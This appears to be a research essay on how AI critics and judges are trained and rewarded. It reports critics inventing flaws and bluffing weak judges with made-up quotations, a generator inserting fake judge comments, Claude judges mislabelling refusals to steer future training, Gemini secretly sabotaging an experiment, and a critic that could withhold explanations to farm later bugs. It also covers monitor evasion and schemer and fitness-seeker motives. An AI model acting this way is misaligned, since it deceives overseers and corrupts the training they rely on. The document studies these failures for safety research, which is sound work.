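These rewards can also reward a critic for inventing a flaw if the resulting revision improves the program. Suppose a critic falsely claims that `largest` crashes on duplicates. If the generator rewrites the function and happens to start `m` at the first element, the new version will also handle negative numbers. The revised program is correct, so the critic earns full reward even though its claim was false.

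Xi and colleagues found that each of the three rewards made the critic's verdicts better on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse on the other. They therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned reward only for correct verdicts. In the second, it earned the revision reward plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic.

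For the smaller of the two main models, this critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time on the MATH benchmark, compared with 65.1% and 69.3% for two methods that rewarded only the results of revision. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage cut the critic's accuracy to 77.7%. The generator answered 48.6% of the questions correctly with the critic's help and 36.9% without it. These results show that the reward affects how well a critic judges answers, but they don't measure how many of the flaws it names are real.

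### Explanations written with the answer in view

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a critic on written explanations before using reinforcement learning. They gave a small language model a maths question, another model's solution and the correct solution, and asked it for a step-by-step critique that didn't mention the correct one. They kept the critiques that reached the right verdict and trained the critic to imitate them without seeing the correct solution. The reinforcement learning then rewarded only the critic's final verdict of True or False.

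Selecting critiques for the right verdict doesn't guarantee good explanations. In manual checks of small samples from two sets of critiques, only 80% and 77% were accurate, even though the model had seen the correct solution.

One published critique reaches the right verdict but gives a wrong explanation. The problem is to find how many games 16 football teams must play so that any three teams include two that have already met. The solution's answer is 65, which the critique correctly rejects in favor of 56. But the critique misstates the condition as avoiding three teams that have all played each other. A critic that imitates it would learn this mistake too.

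Yang and colleagues also trained a critic on data in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong. It soon began to answer False to nearly everything. Answering False is correct about 75% of the time on such data, but only half the time when right and wrong solutions are equally common. Balancing the data solved the problem.

The reward didn't favor finding faults, since a correct True earned as much as a correct False. But the critic would have looked relentlessly hostile to anyone who didn't know what it had trained on.

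With balanced data, reinforcement learning made the critic more useful. The researchers had a small model answer each question 16 times and used the critic's verdicts to weight a vote among the answers. The vote was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 55.5% with a critic trained only by imitation and 55.7% for a simple majority vote. For a larger model, the figures were 63.0%, 62.2% and 61.8%. The experiments don't show whether imitation reduced inventions, because the original model could hardly write usable critiques for comparison.

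### What these changes reveal about motive

If a critic invents fewer flaws once its reward depends on the flaws being real, or if its explanations improve after it imitates better ones, training has shaped what it reports. Neither result shows that the critic wants faults to exist. It may have learned which explanations earn reward, and several motives, or none, could produce the same reports.

The changes in reward also took effect only through further training, so they are weak evidence of a goal. The Codex reviewer changes its reports immediately when developers give it new instructions, but they built it to follow instructions.

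Most of these rewards give a critic no reason to prefer faulty work. DeepSeek's critic can earn a reward of 1 on either a sound proof or a flawed one, but this is probably harder with a flawed proof, because the critic has to identify a real issue. If the critic came to want whatever made its reward easiest to earn, it might well prefer sound proofs.

Under the correction reward in *Critique-RL*, by contrast, a critic can earn 1 if the original answer is wrong but at most 0.2 if it is right. A critic that valued this reward could benefit from more mistakes whenever the generator was likely enough to fix them. But the critic in the experiment had no influence over the original answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have encouraged mistakes if it could.

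## Is the critic searching against the work or against whoever judges its critique?

Whether the critic searches against the work or against the judge depends on how it is rewarded. If it is rewarded when a program fails a checked test, training favours inputs that break the program. If it is rewarded when a judge believes its critique, training favours anything that helps convince the judge, and a false flaw can be as convincing as a real one. In one large experiment, a critic trained to convince a weak judge learned to bluff, but the judge's verdicts were still more reliable with the critic than without it.

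A judge here is a person or model that reads an answer and the arguments about it, then decides whether the answer is right, usually without running anything.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a critic reviews the repaired version of `largest`, which has no bug, and claims that it crashes on duplicates. A validator runs the function on [5, 5] and gets 5, so the critic earns nothing. Suppose instead that eight readers vote on the function, and the critic earns the share of votes against it. If the claim persuades five of them to vote against the function, the critic earns 0.625. If the critic had reported no bug, the readers would probably have approved the function and the critic would have earned close to 0.

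When belief decides the reward, the chance that a critique succeeds is

P(real) × P(believed if real) + P(false) × P(believed if false).

A critic can raise this number by finding more real flaws, explaining them more clearly, or making false ones more believable. With a reliable test, which confirms every real flaw and no false one, only finding more real flaws raises it.

A critic has little need to bluff about the original `largest`, because the list [-3, -1] is easy to find and explain. If a program is correct, the critic can win only by bluffing. So as a generator improves and more of its programs are correct, a critic rewarded for being believed has less to gain from looking for bugs and relatively more from learning to persuade.

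Generators face the same pressure, and Wen and colleagues use it to explain why RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. They call this "U-Sophistry" (U for "unintended") because the developers never meant the model to mislead anyone. A critic under similar pressure would persuade people that right answers are wrong.

### Training a critic to win over a judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests such a critic on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards instead of people. The generator writes a solution, the critic writes a short critique, and a weaker model reads both and judges whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is the remaining share. One model plays both roles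 and learns from both, while the judge stays fixed. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", who should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did. Another prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, and the critic ended up behaving the same way under both because the reward had overridden the instructions.

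The trained critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also nitpicked the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Nitpicks sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It then relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge.

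The critic's role and reward formula were the same in both cases, so the difference suggests the critic's invented flaws depended on what the judge would accept. But the researchers describe these patterns from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, and they don't report how often the critic invented a flaw.

Long critiques swayed even the stronger judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They mention a parallel experiment by Wells and others, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques.

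Yet training with a critic worked better than training without one. Without the critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained them 30% of the way through training, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With the critic, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers more closely for much longer. The generator's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Even the weakened judge did better with the bluffing critic than with none, and better still when the generator could reply.

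A further experiment tested a critic's ability to recognise wrong solutions separately from its ability to convince the judge. The researchers trained only the critic, on solutions from a fixed generator, and used the correct answers in its reward. One version was rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The model could evidently learn to recognise wrong solutions, but the judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy, for the model to learn how to convince it. A critic may therefore get little reward for finding a real flaw if it can't get the judge to accept it.

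Skill at persuasion may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. A generator rewarded by the judge earned nearly as much on new problems as on its training problems, but the gap was much wider when the reward was based on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If this holds for critics too, a style of accusation that makes a reader doubt `largest` could work on thousands of other functions, while [-3, -1] exposes only a particular kind of bug.

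### When judges check and when they defer

A false critique does less harm if the judge checks it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this with critics that were not trained to win and could agree or disagree with the answer. They tested three pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming-contest problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. They compared the judge's verdicts with and without a critic. In both conditions, the model that wrote the answer also argued for it.

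In three of the five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers, with each kind scored separately. The share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed. The critics' own mistakes were mostly missed flaws rather than invented ones.

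In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. These critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less when there was a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues found that it summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. These critics were not rewarded for exploiting this, but a critic in training could learn to do so.

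It also matters whether anyone answers the critic. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and others, models argued about a story that an AI judge couldn't read. More persuasive models made the judge more accurate when two argued against each other, but less accurate when one argued alone. The judge believed the lone model about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) repeated the comparison with a judge calibrated so that its confidence should match how often it is right. Training the debaters to win still made the judge more accurate.

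*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, which could easily be due to chance.

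Results with model judges were mixed. In one set of trials, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%. That drop could be due to chance.

A critique that nobody answers is more like the lone argument than the debate. Letting the generator reply may therefore protect people from false critiques, but only partly. Even after a debate, the people in this experiment did not do much better than chance.

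### Turner's argument about graders

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that weak judges are not the whole problem. In his example, a mother who wants her son to work hard could raise him to care about working hard, or to care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. In the second case, he gains whenever he can make idleness look like effort, which gives him a reason to study her blind spots that he wouldn't have in the first. Improving a grader makes its mistakes harder to find, but an agent that aims for a high score still has a reason to look for them. Turner concludes that developers shouldn't try to build an agent with that aim.

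Turner adds in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that an agent's own values don't have to withstand this kind of search. For example, an agent that values learning will try to avoid being fooled about what it has learned, because being fooled would lead it to learn less.

A reward model graded CriticGPT's critiques. A critic that wanted high scores would look for false claims that the reward model overrated, while one that wanted to report real bugs would have no reason to make them. On the original `largest`, both critics would probably report [-3, -1]. On the repaired version, the critic that wanted to report real bugs would report nothing, and the one that wanted high scores would look for the most believable false claim.

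But Turner's argument is about what an agent wants, and he doesn't claim that every model trained with a grader wants the grader's approval. Reward strengthens whatever habits led to it. If reports of real bugs score well, a critic might learn to make them without caring about the score.

The search procedure that runs on top of CriticGPT fits Turner's description more closely, because it chooses critiques by their scores. Suppose its 28 candidates were equally good, and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed. Ignoring the bonus for length, the winning critique's score would on average be too high by about two standard deviations of that error. The actual candidates share much of their text, so the effect is probably smaller, but the procedure still favours critiques that the reward model overrates.

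Other researchers replied that an agent can also learn the wrong values. The mother has to reward her son for something, and if she sometimes rewards the mere appearance of effort, he may come to value appearances. If raters believe reports of bugs that don't exist and reward them, a critic may come to value reports that sound plausible. It would then invent flaws even though it wasn't trying to influence anyone's verdict. The researchers also pointed out that a grader needn't be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its errors. Even developers who want an agent to care about the work itself need accurate judgments to train it.

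Turner's defenders answered that an agent with slightly wrong values at least isn't looking for ways to deceive its makers. Their opponents doubted that the outcome would be any better, because an agent that pursues the wrong thing effectively enough does harm whether or not it tries to deceive anyone.

The experiment with the weakened judge can't settle this dispute, because a critic that wanted votes and one that had merely learned to bluff would both have made up quotations. Either way, the made-up quotations earned reward because the judge believed them, so better checking during training would help.

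### Critiques that come with a witness

One remedy is to reward only claims that come with evidence someone can check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define a critique as a claim c together with a witness w. A verifier V, with a limited budget B of time or effort, then checks the witness against the question q and the answer a:

Check_V(w; q, a, B).

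The verifier upholds the critic's witness, rejects it or leaves it unresolved, and the critique is valid only if the verifier upholds the witness. The verifier must be sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness, and it should need to examine only a small part of the answer.

On the original `largest`, a verifier would accept [-3, -1] as an input that exposes a bug and reject [5, 5]. If a critique gives no input, the verifier has nothing to check, however persuasive the wording. The critic can win only by finding an input that really fails, so it has to go back to searching the program.

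Running tests already applies this principle to code. A witness can also be a counterexample to one step of a proof, or two sentences that contradict each other. Even a check that takes very little compute would have exposed some of the bluffs in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, since a program can search the text for a quoted sentence. A meta-verifier is less secure, because a critic may learn to make it accept false critiques as well.

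Marro and colleagues used witnesses to compare eight models in mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions and attempted each other's, producing 2,464 answers. The model that wrote a question could then challenge another model's answer to it. Both sides could argue for up to five turns before a panel of other models voted on the claim. If the panel disagreed, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided. Judges could reject a critique for making too many claims, to keep critics from listing dozens in the hope that one was right, but no critic tried this.

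Weak models judged these narrow claims well. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each model, including the old GPT-3.5, the resulting rankings correlated with the human-based ones at 0.98 or higher. But a ranking can stay the same despite some wrong verdicts, and nobody had trained these critics to fool the judges. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the critic's training rewarded it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

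A valid witness shows that an answer is wrong, but the lack of one doesn't show that the answer is right. Marro and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that critics had failed to refute, where both answers were to the same question. Another model flagged 4.2% of the pairs as contradictory, which would mean that at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong.

### Faults that no short check can settle

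Some complaints are matters of taste. A validator can confirm that `largest` has a variable called `m`, but not that `m` is a bad name. OpenAI's account of the original debate proposal suggests that two models can narrow a complicated disagreement to a claim simple enough for a person to judge. Its example is where best to go on holiday. The models could narrow that to the price of a flight to Alaska, but facts like that don't settle whether someone would enjoy Alaska more than a beach.

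Other complaints depend on what the user intended, like the one about `largest` and the empty list. Marro and colleagues treat such cases as claims that the question is ill-posed, and the witness can be a pair of incompatible readings. If the judges uphold the claim, they drop the question and neither side wins. Dropping the question works for a benchmark, but a code reviewer still has to decide whether to report the problem.

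A critic could also exploit a validator that doesn't check whether the task allows an input. The list [1, "a"] crashes even the repaired `largest`, because Python can't compare a number with text. A validator that checks only for crashes would accept this as a bug, although the task was to find the largest number.

Missing arguments are another difficult case. Marro and colleagues let a critic object that an answer is too obscure to check by pointing to a particular gap, such as an undefined symbol or an unsupported claim. Even when the gap is obvious, its importance depends on what readers know and how much time they have. Almost every proof leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always object to an omission. Most of the false alarms that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-5.5's reviews came from this kind of excessive strictness. Letting the generator fill in the gap can help, because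 the judge then has a step to check.

Some real faults cannot be confirmed quickly. If a critic says that a program never stops on some input, running it for an hour shows only that it takes more than an hour. If a bug appears once in 100,000 runs because two parts of a program act in the wrong order, a single run will almost certainly miss it. A critic that got no reward for reporting such faults would learn to leave them out.

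Developers could let a reader judge these faults and reward the critic less for them, but the critic could then again earn reward by persuading the reader. Suppose a confirmed witness earns 1, and a complaint without one earns 0.2 if the reader believes it. If the reader believes half of the critic's bluffs, each bluff earns 0.1 on average, more than the critic would get by saying nothing. A penalty of more than 0.2 for each complaint the reader rejects would make bluffing worse than saying nothing. But if the critic became persuasive enough that the reader believed 80% of its bluffs, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8, which would also discourage honest complaints that the reader might fail to understand.

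## Does a search for faults amount to a goal?

A critic can search for faults without having a goal of its own, because training that rewards finding faults doesn't necessarily produce a model that pursues them. A trained critic that changed its reports as soon as it learned that they had different consequences would be stronger evidence of a goal. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did this when they graded other models. But they misreported by being too lenient, and they were general-purpose models rather than specialised fault-finders.

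### What training selects and what the critic pursues

When developers train a test-generating judge, the training algorithm searches for behaviour that earns reward. The trained judge may have learned only a rule of thumb, such as trying negative numbers whenever a running maximum starts at 0. It could follow this rule without representing success.

The critic may instead compare candidate inputs by some internal standard and choose the best. Evan Hubinger and others called this "learned optimization" in 2019, and pointed out that the model's standard need not match the reward. For instance, the critic might come to prefer inputs that crash a program over inputs that expose a subtle error, because crashes were common in its training. Alex Turner likewise argued in 2022 that a trained model need not want reward, or even think about it.

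Even if a critic searches for faults internally, it may do so only because it was prompted to. A goal of its own would have to keep shaping its behaviour when nobody was asking for faults.

### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the system observes. A rock can be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A mouse is an agent because, even if it goes right when the cheese is usually on the right, it would go left if it learned that someone had moved the cheese there.

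For an AI model, the answer depends on whether its training counts as part of the system. *Discovering Agents* illustrates this with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat behaves as before, but engineers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Similarly, if developers changed what earned reward, reinforcement learning would produce a different critic, but a critic that had already been trained would generally behave as before. The paper therefore counts the training process as an agent, but not most of the policies it produces.

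A critic built on a language model is a harder case, because someone can tell it in a prompt that something has changed, for instance that the validator now accepts any claim about duplicates. If the critic immediately switches to making such claims, it has adapted without further training.

This definition is less demanding than what most people mean by wanting something. Even the simple search procedure used with CriticGPT would arguably satisfy it. If researchers swapped in a reward model that favoured complaints about variable names, the procedure would immediately start selecting those complaints.

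*Discovering Agents* also suggests telling an end from a means by cutting the link between them. A critic might look for real bugs only because they get its reports accepted. If acceptance no longer depended on whether a bug was real, that critic should stop looking for real bugs, while one that valued them for themselves would keep looking.

### Scoring a suspected goal

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number:

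score = max over q of E[Σ (log q(d | x) − log(1/n))].

Here d is the system's choice, x is the information it has, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. Each q is a prediction of how a system would behave if it pursued the suspected goal with a given degree of success and were otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than a blind guess. With two options, the score ranges from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

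The same calculation works for critics. Suppose half the programs are faulty, and a critic must either report a bug or approve the program. One critic is always right. Another reports a bug in every program, and correctly identifies the real bug when there is one.

| Suspected goal | Critic that is always right | Critic that always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 0.69 | 0 |
| Bugs confirmed by a reliable validator | 0.35 | 0.35 |
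| Reports believed by a reader who believes everything | 0 | 0.69 |

The middle row can't distinguish the two critics. Both report every faulty program. In a sound program, neither choice can produce a confirmed bug, so the suspected goal doesn't predict which one a critic will make. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

The 0.69 in the bottom row does not prove that the second critic wants people to believe it. When the reader believes everything, the critic is believed whenever it objects, and any fixed behaviour looks like a goal if the goal is defined as that same behaviour. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. The suspected goal has to be something that the critic's words may or may not bring about.

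Success is also weak evidence of a goal when the task is easy. In one experiment, researchers enlarged the area of a grid that counted as the goal, and the score for reaching it fell. By the same reasoning, finding bugs in programs full of bugs reveals little about what a critic pursues.

The measure also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. If all of a system's influence on a later outcome passes through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A critic that wanted praise, and could get it only through confirmed bugs, would look at least as intent on confirmed bugs as on praise. The score also covers only the situations that researchers test, so a critic's score on faulty code is weak evidence of what it would do with sound code.

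### Language models with goals that people gave them

Researchers have begun to measure how single-mindedly language models pursue goals set by a user. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance with the best it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_max − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ the performance of random choices, and R_max an estimate of the best the model could do, which the researchers get by testing each of the needed skills separately. Suppose a critic catches 50 of 100 bugs, random guessing would catch 20, and the critic's separate skills suggest it could catch 80. Its goal-directedness is then 30/60, or 0.5.

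The researchers asked eight models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. Most models scored below 1. They could estimate heights well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more persistent, but the result suggests that a critic may stop looking too early and miss a bug it could have found. A score of 1 would show that the critic was diligent, but not that it had a goal nobody gave it.

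Models can also move towards things that don't help with the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square. In some mazes, it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key.

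The model had probably learned to associate keys with progress, since keys in puzzles usually matter, although an observer might conclude that it wanted keys. A critic that objects to sound code may be doing something similar if its training taught it that code usually has a bug.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was planning. Its actions were broadly consistent with this information. So a language model can represent a target and plan towards it, at least when the prompt names the target. A similar study of a critic could check whether its reports depend more on its internal estimate of how likely the bug is to be real or how likely the report is to be accepted.

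Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these measures can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a critic might be after a bug in this program, bugs in general, or any report that gets accepted. They add that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. Much the same is true of a critic reviewing a flawless program. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well the researcher's chosen description fits the system.

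This is a good reason to distrust a single score for whether a critic "has a goal", but a weaker reason to distrust specific predictions. We can find out whether a critic will invent a crash on duplicates after learning that the validator accepts such claims, without deciding what to call the cause.

### Six motives that earn the same reward

Very different motives can lead to the same behaviour during training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, from December 2025, asks which motives would make a model act in ways that cause training to keep those motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 sequel from an AI safety organisation, describes three families that would do well:

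- Fitness-seekers pursue reward or something closely tied to it, such as being the model that the developers deploy.
- Schemers pursue some long-term aim, and seek reward only because that keeps them in use.
- "Kludges" are bundles of narrower drives that together happen to earn high reward.

Suppose a critic trains only on faulty programs and earns a point whenever a reliable validator confirms a bug. At least six motives would lead it to report [-3, -1] on the original `largest`. Those motives would lead it to behave differently in situations that the training left out.

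| What the critic pursues | On flawless work | If nobody will check | If told that a false flaw will pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Approves it, unless it makes a mistake | Reports the bugs it believes are real | Doesn't report the false flaw |
| Readers' approval | Writes what it expects readers to like | The same | Reports it if readers will be pleased |
| Accepted flaws | Looks for any claim that might be accepted | Reports freely, if unchecked claims count as accepted | Reports it |
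| Reward | Tries a doubtful claim, since approval earned nothing in training | Does what training would have rewarded, or loses interest if it thinks training is over | Reports it if passing brings reward |
| Nothing beyond its habits | Often objects, because every training program had a bug | Does the same as before | Does the same as before, unless the wording triggers a habit |
| An unrelated long-term aim | Does whatever keeps people's trust | Does whatever serves the aim | Reports it only if that serves the aim |

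No single column is enough to identify a motive. A critic that objects to flawless work might want its objections accepted or want reward, but it might just as well have learned to expect a bug. If it makes the false claim once it knows the claim will be accepted, habit becomes a less likely explanation, but several others remain.

Developers could use what Redwood Research calls "honest tests" to find out whether a critic wants reward or wants the flaws it reports to be accepted. They would truthfully offer the model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A critic that wanted reward would set it to the maximum and have no more reason to look for flaws, while one that wanted its flaws accepted would have no reason to stop looking. However, a model might not believe the offer, and one that wanted to be deployed would turn it down because accepting would expose it.

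Redwood Research thinks single-goal motives are plausible because one simple goal can guide a model in every kind of task. A schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its real aim. Training would never include a case where seeking reward stops serving that aim, so this extra reasoning might fade and leave a model that simply seeks reward. Redwood Research still expects real models to have mixed motives.

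The argument from simplicity seems weaker for a critic trained on one narrow task. A few habits may be enough to find bugs in short programs, and its training includes few situations in which a general goal would work better. But most critics are built on general-purpose language models, so they may retain motives from their earlier training.

### Which tests researchers have run

Jin and Chen's results on correct programs are weak evidence about motive, because a critic that misreads the code gives the same answer as one that is looking for something to report.

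Other experiments changed the context around the code. Shahriar and colleagues gave models a supposed earlier verdict, which could change what a model believed about the code, but not the consequences of its answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues changed which claims would succeed by weakening the judge in their debate experiment, but their critic learned to bluff only through further training.

None of those experiments tested a trained critic after telling it that nobody would check its reports or that a false flaw would be accepted. A simple test would use the repaired `largest` function and three prompts. The first would state that the validator automatically accepts any claim about duplicates, the second that it automatically rejects them, and the third would not mention duplicates. A critic that aimed only to be accurate would approve the function each time. One that aimed to get flaws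 accepted would report a crash on duplicates only after the first prompt.

The prompt about rejection is a necessary control because merely mentioning duplicates could lead the critic to report such a bug. If so, the false claim should become more common after both prompts that mention them. A critic might also take the promise of acceptance as a hint that the user wants such claims. One way to test this is to add that the user needs an accurate review and see whether the false claim goes away.

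### Judges that protected refusals

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, reports an experiment of this form on models acting as judges. Each judge read a record of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing, on ethical grounds, an order to help with either experiments meant to distress AI models or a system for surveilling citizens. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. Claude had refused in all 18 records, so the correct label was always NON_COMPLIANT.

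The researchers varied one sentence about how the label would be used. In the standard version, records labelled NON_COMPLIANT would become negative examples, which would train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, records labelled COMPLIANT would become the negative examples. A third version left the sentence out.

With the standard sentence, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Its error rate was 27.8% without the sentence and 16.7% with the consequence reversed. Reversing the consequence cut Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. Three other Claude models were wrong in 62–83% of calls with the standard sentence, and four models from other companies in 1–14%.

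The records and the correct label stayed the same, and nobody retrained the judges between versions. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the Claude judges were therefore choosing labels partly for their effects. Their written reasoning also suggested this. In one case, Mythos Preview acknowledged that the literal answer was NON_COMPLIANT, noted that this label would teach future models not to refuse, and answered COMPLIANT. Such reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but if the consequence didn't matter, it is hard to explain why reversing it had an effect.

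Some of the wrong labels depended on loose instructions, which let a few judges count Claude's refusal as compliance with Anthropic's principles. When Lynch and colleagues specified that any refusal, even an ethical one, counts as NON_COMPLIANT, Mythos Preview's error rate with the standard sentence fell to 6.7%, and the other Claude models' rates fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%. But Mythos Preview also failed to give a valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to. Anthropic's published rules for Claude allow it to refuse openly but not to influence training by giving a false answer.

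In another version, the researchers kept the original instructions and added an option to decline. The Claude judges mostly declined, but with the standard sentence several still gave the wrong label, including Mythos Preview in 4.4% of calls and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. With the consequence reversed, no Claude judge was wrong in more than 3.3% of calls. The errors that remained with the standard sentence are the best evidence of a motive, because the judges could easily and honestly have declined to help with training they objected to.

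The effect also appeared in longer tasks, in which one model questioned another at length, wrote a report on its behaviour and then labelled it. With the standard consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, the models gave no wrong labels in 30 runs.

In each of these errors, the judge was lenient and failed to report disobedience it had seen. But the experiment could not have revealed undue severity, because every record contained a refusal, so the unfavourable label was always correct. To test for severity, researchers would need records in which a model carried out a harmful order, and they would need to tell the judge that the label COMPLIANT would reinforce that behaviour. A judge that cared about which behaviours future models learn might then falsely report that the model had disobeyed.

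The researchers chose records on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the low rates for other companies' models don't show that those models would judge honestly on every subject. The judges might also have suspected a test. One instance of Opus 4.7 wrote that the whole set-up was "designed to manipulate my training".

### Habits, values and a taste for faults

On a sceptical reading, nothing here is evidence of a goal of finding faults. The known behaviour of trained critics is consistent with habits and instructions, and when a new reward changed what they reported, it did so by training them further. Lynch and colleagues' judges had no special training in finding faults and protected the model they were judging. They probably learned to value ethical refusals in their general training, then read in the prompt that an honest label would work against such refusals.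 They made far fewer errors when the prompt included no consequence.

The same experiment can also be read with more concern. It shows that a general-purpose model can bring its own values to a narrow judging task and misreport what it has seen to serve them. A critic built on such a model may inherit those values and could act on them by keeping quiet about a real fault, which users would find harder to notice than an invented one. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research assistant, objected to an experiment and, in 11 of 20 runs, secretly sabotaged the work. The researchers warn that a reviewer with the same objection might let such sabotage pass.

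How likely a critic is to keep quiet depends on its motive. Redwood Research argues that a model that sought only reward would probably report another copy's misbehaviour, because its own reward would not depend on what happened to that copy. It might stop reporting once the misbehaviour became too subtle for developers to confirm, since it would no longer expect a reward. A model that wanted to stay in use could have a reason to keep quiet from the start if a report might lead developers to withdraw both copies.

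Developers could also make such motives harder to see by retraining critics until none failed an honest test. The result might be a critic that had learned to distrust the offer, or one that hid its goal because it wanted to be deployed.

So far, there is better evidence that critics inherit values than that critic training gives them a goal. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving the same model the three prompts about duplicates before and after it trains as a critic. If the model made the false claim only after critic training, and only when the prompt promised that the claim would be accepted, the sceptical reading would be much harder to defend.

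## Does a critic's interest reach beyond the single review?

When a critic earns a separate reward for each review, training gives it no reason to influence the next one. Developers can create such a reason without changing the reward, for example by training several critics and keeping those that find the most flaws. In one experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a language model to write easy tests that it could pass later, and a myopic training method prevented this. Researchers have studied these incentives in games and small tasks, but not in critics that could keep a generator making mistakes, so we don't know whether a critic would learn to do so.

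### What a reward per review leaves out

Suppose the generator learns from the critic's reports, and the critic can report the bug in the original `largest` in two ways. It could explain the bug fully, which would teach the generator never to start a running maximum at 0. Or it could report only that [-3, -1] fails. That would get this function fixed, but the generator would make the same mistake in its next program, and the critic could report it again. A critic that wanted as many confirmed bugs as possible over a year would report only the failing input.

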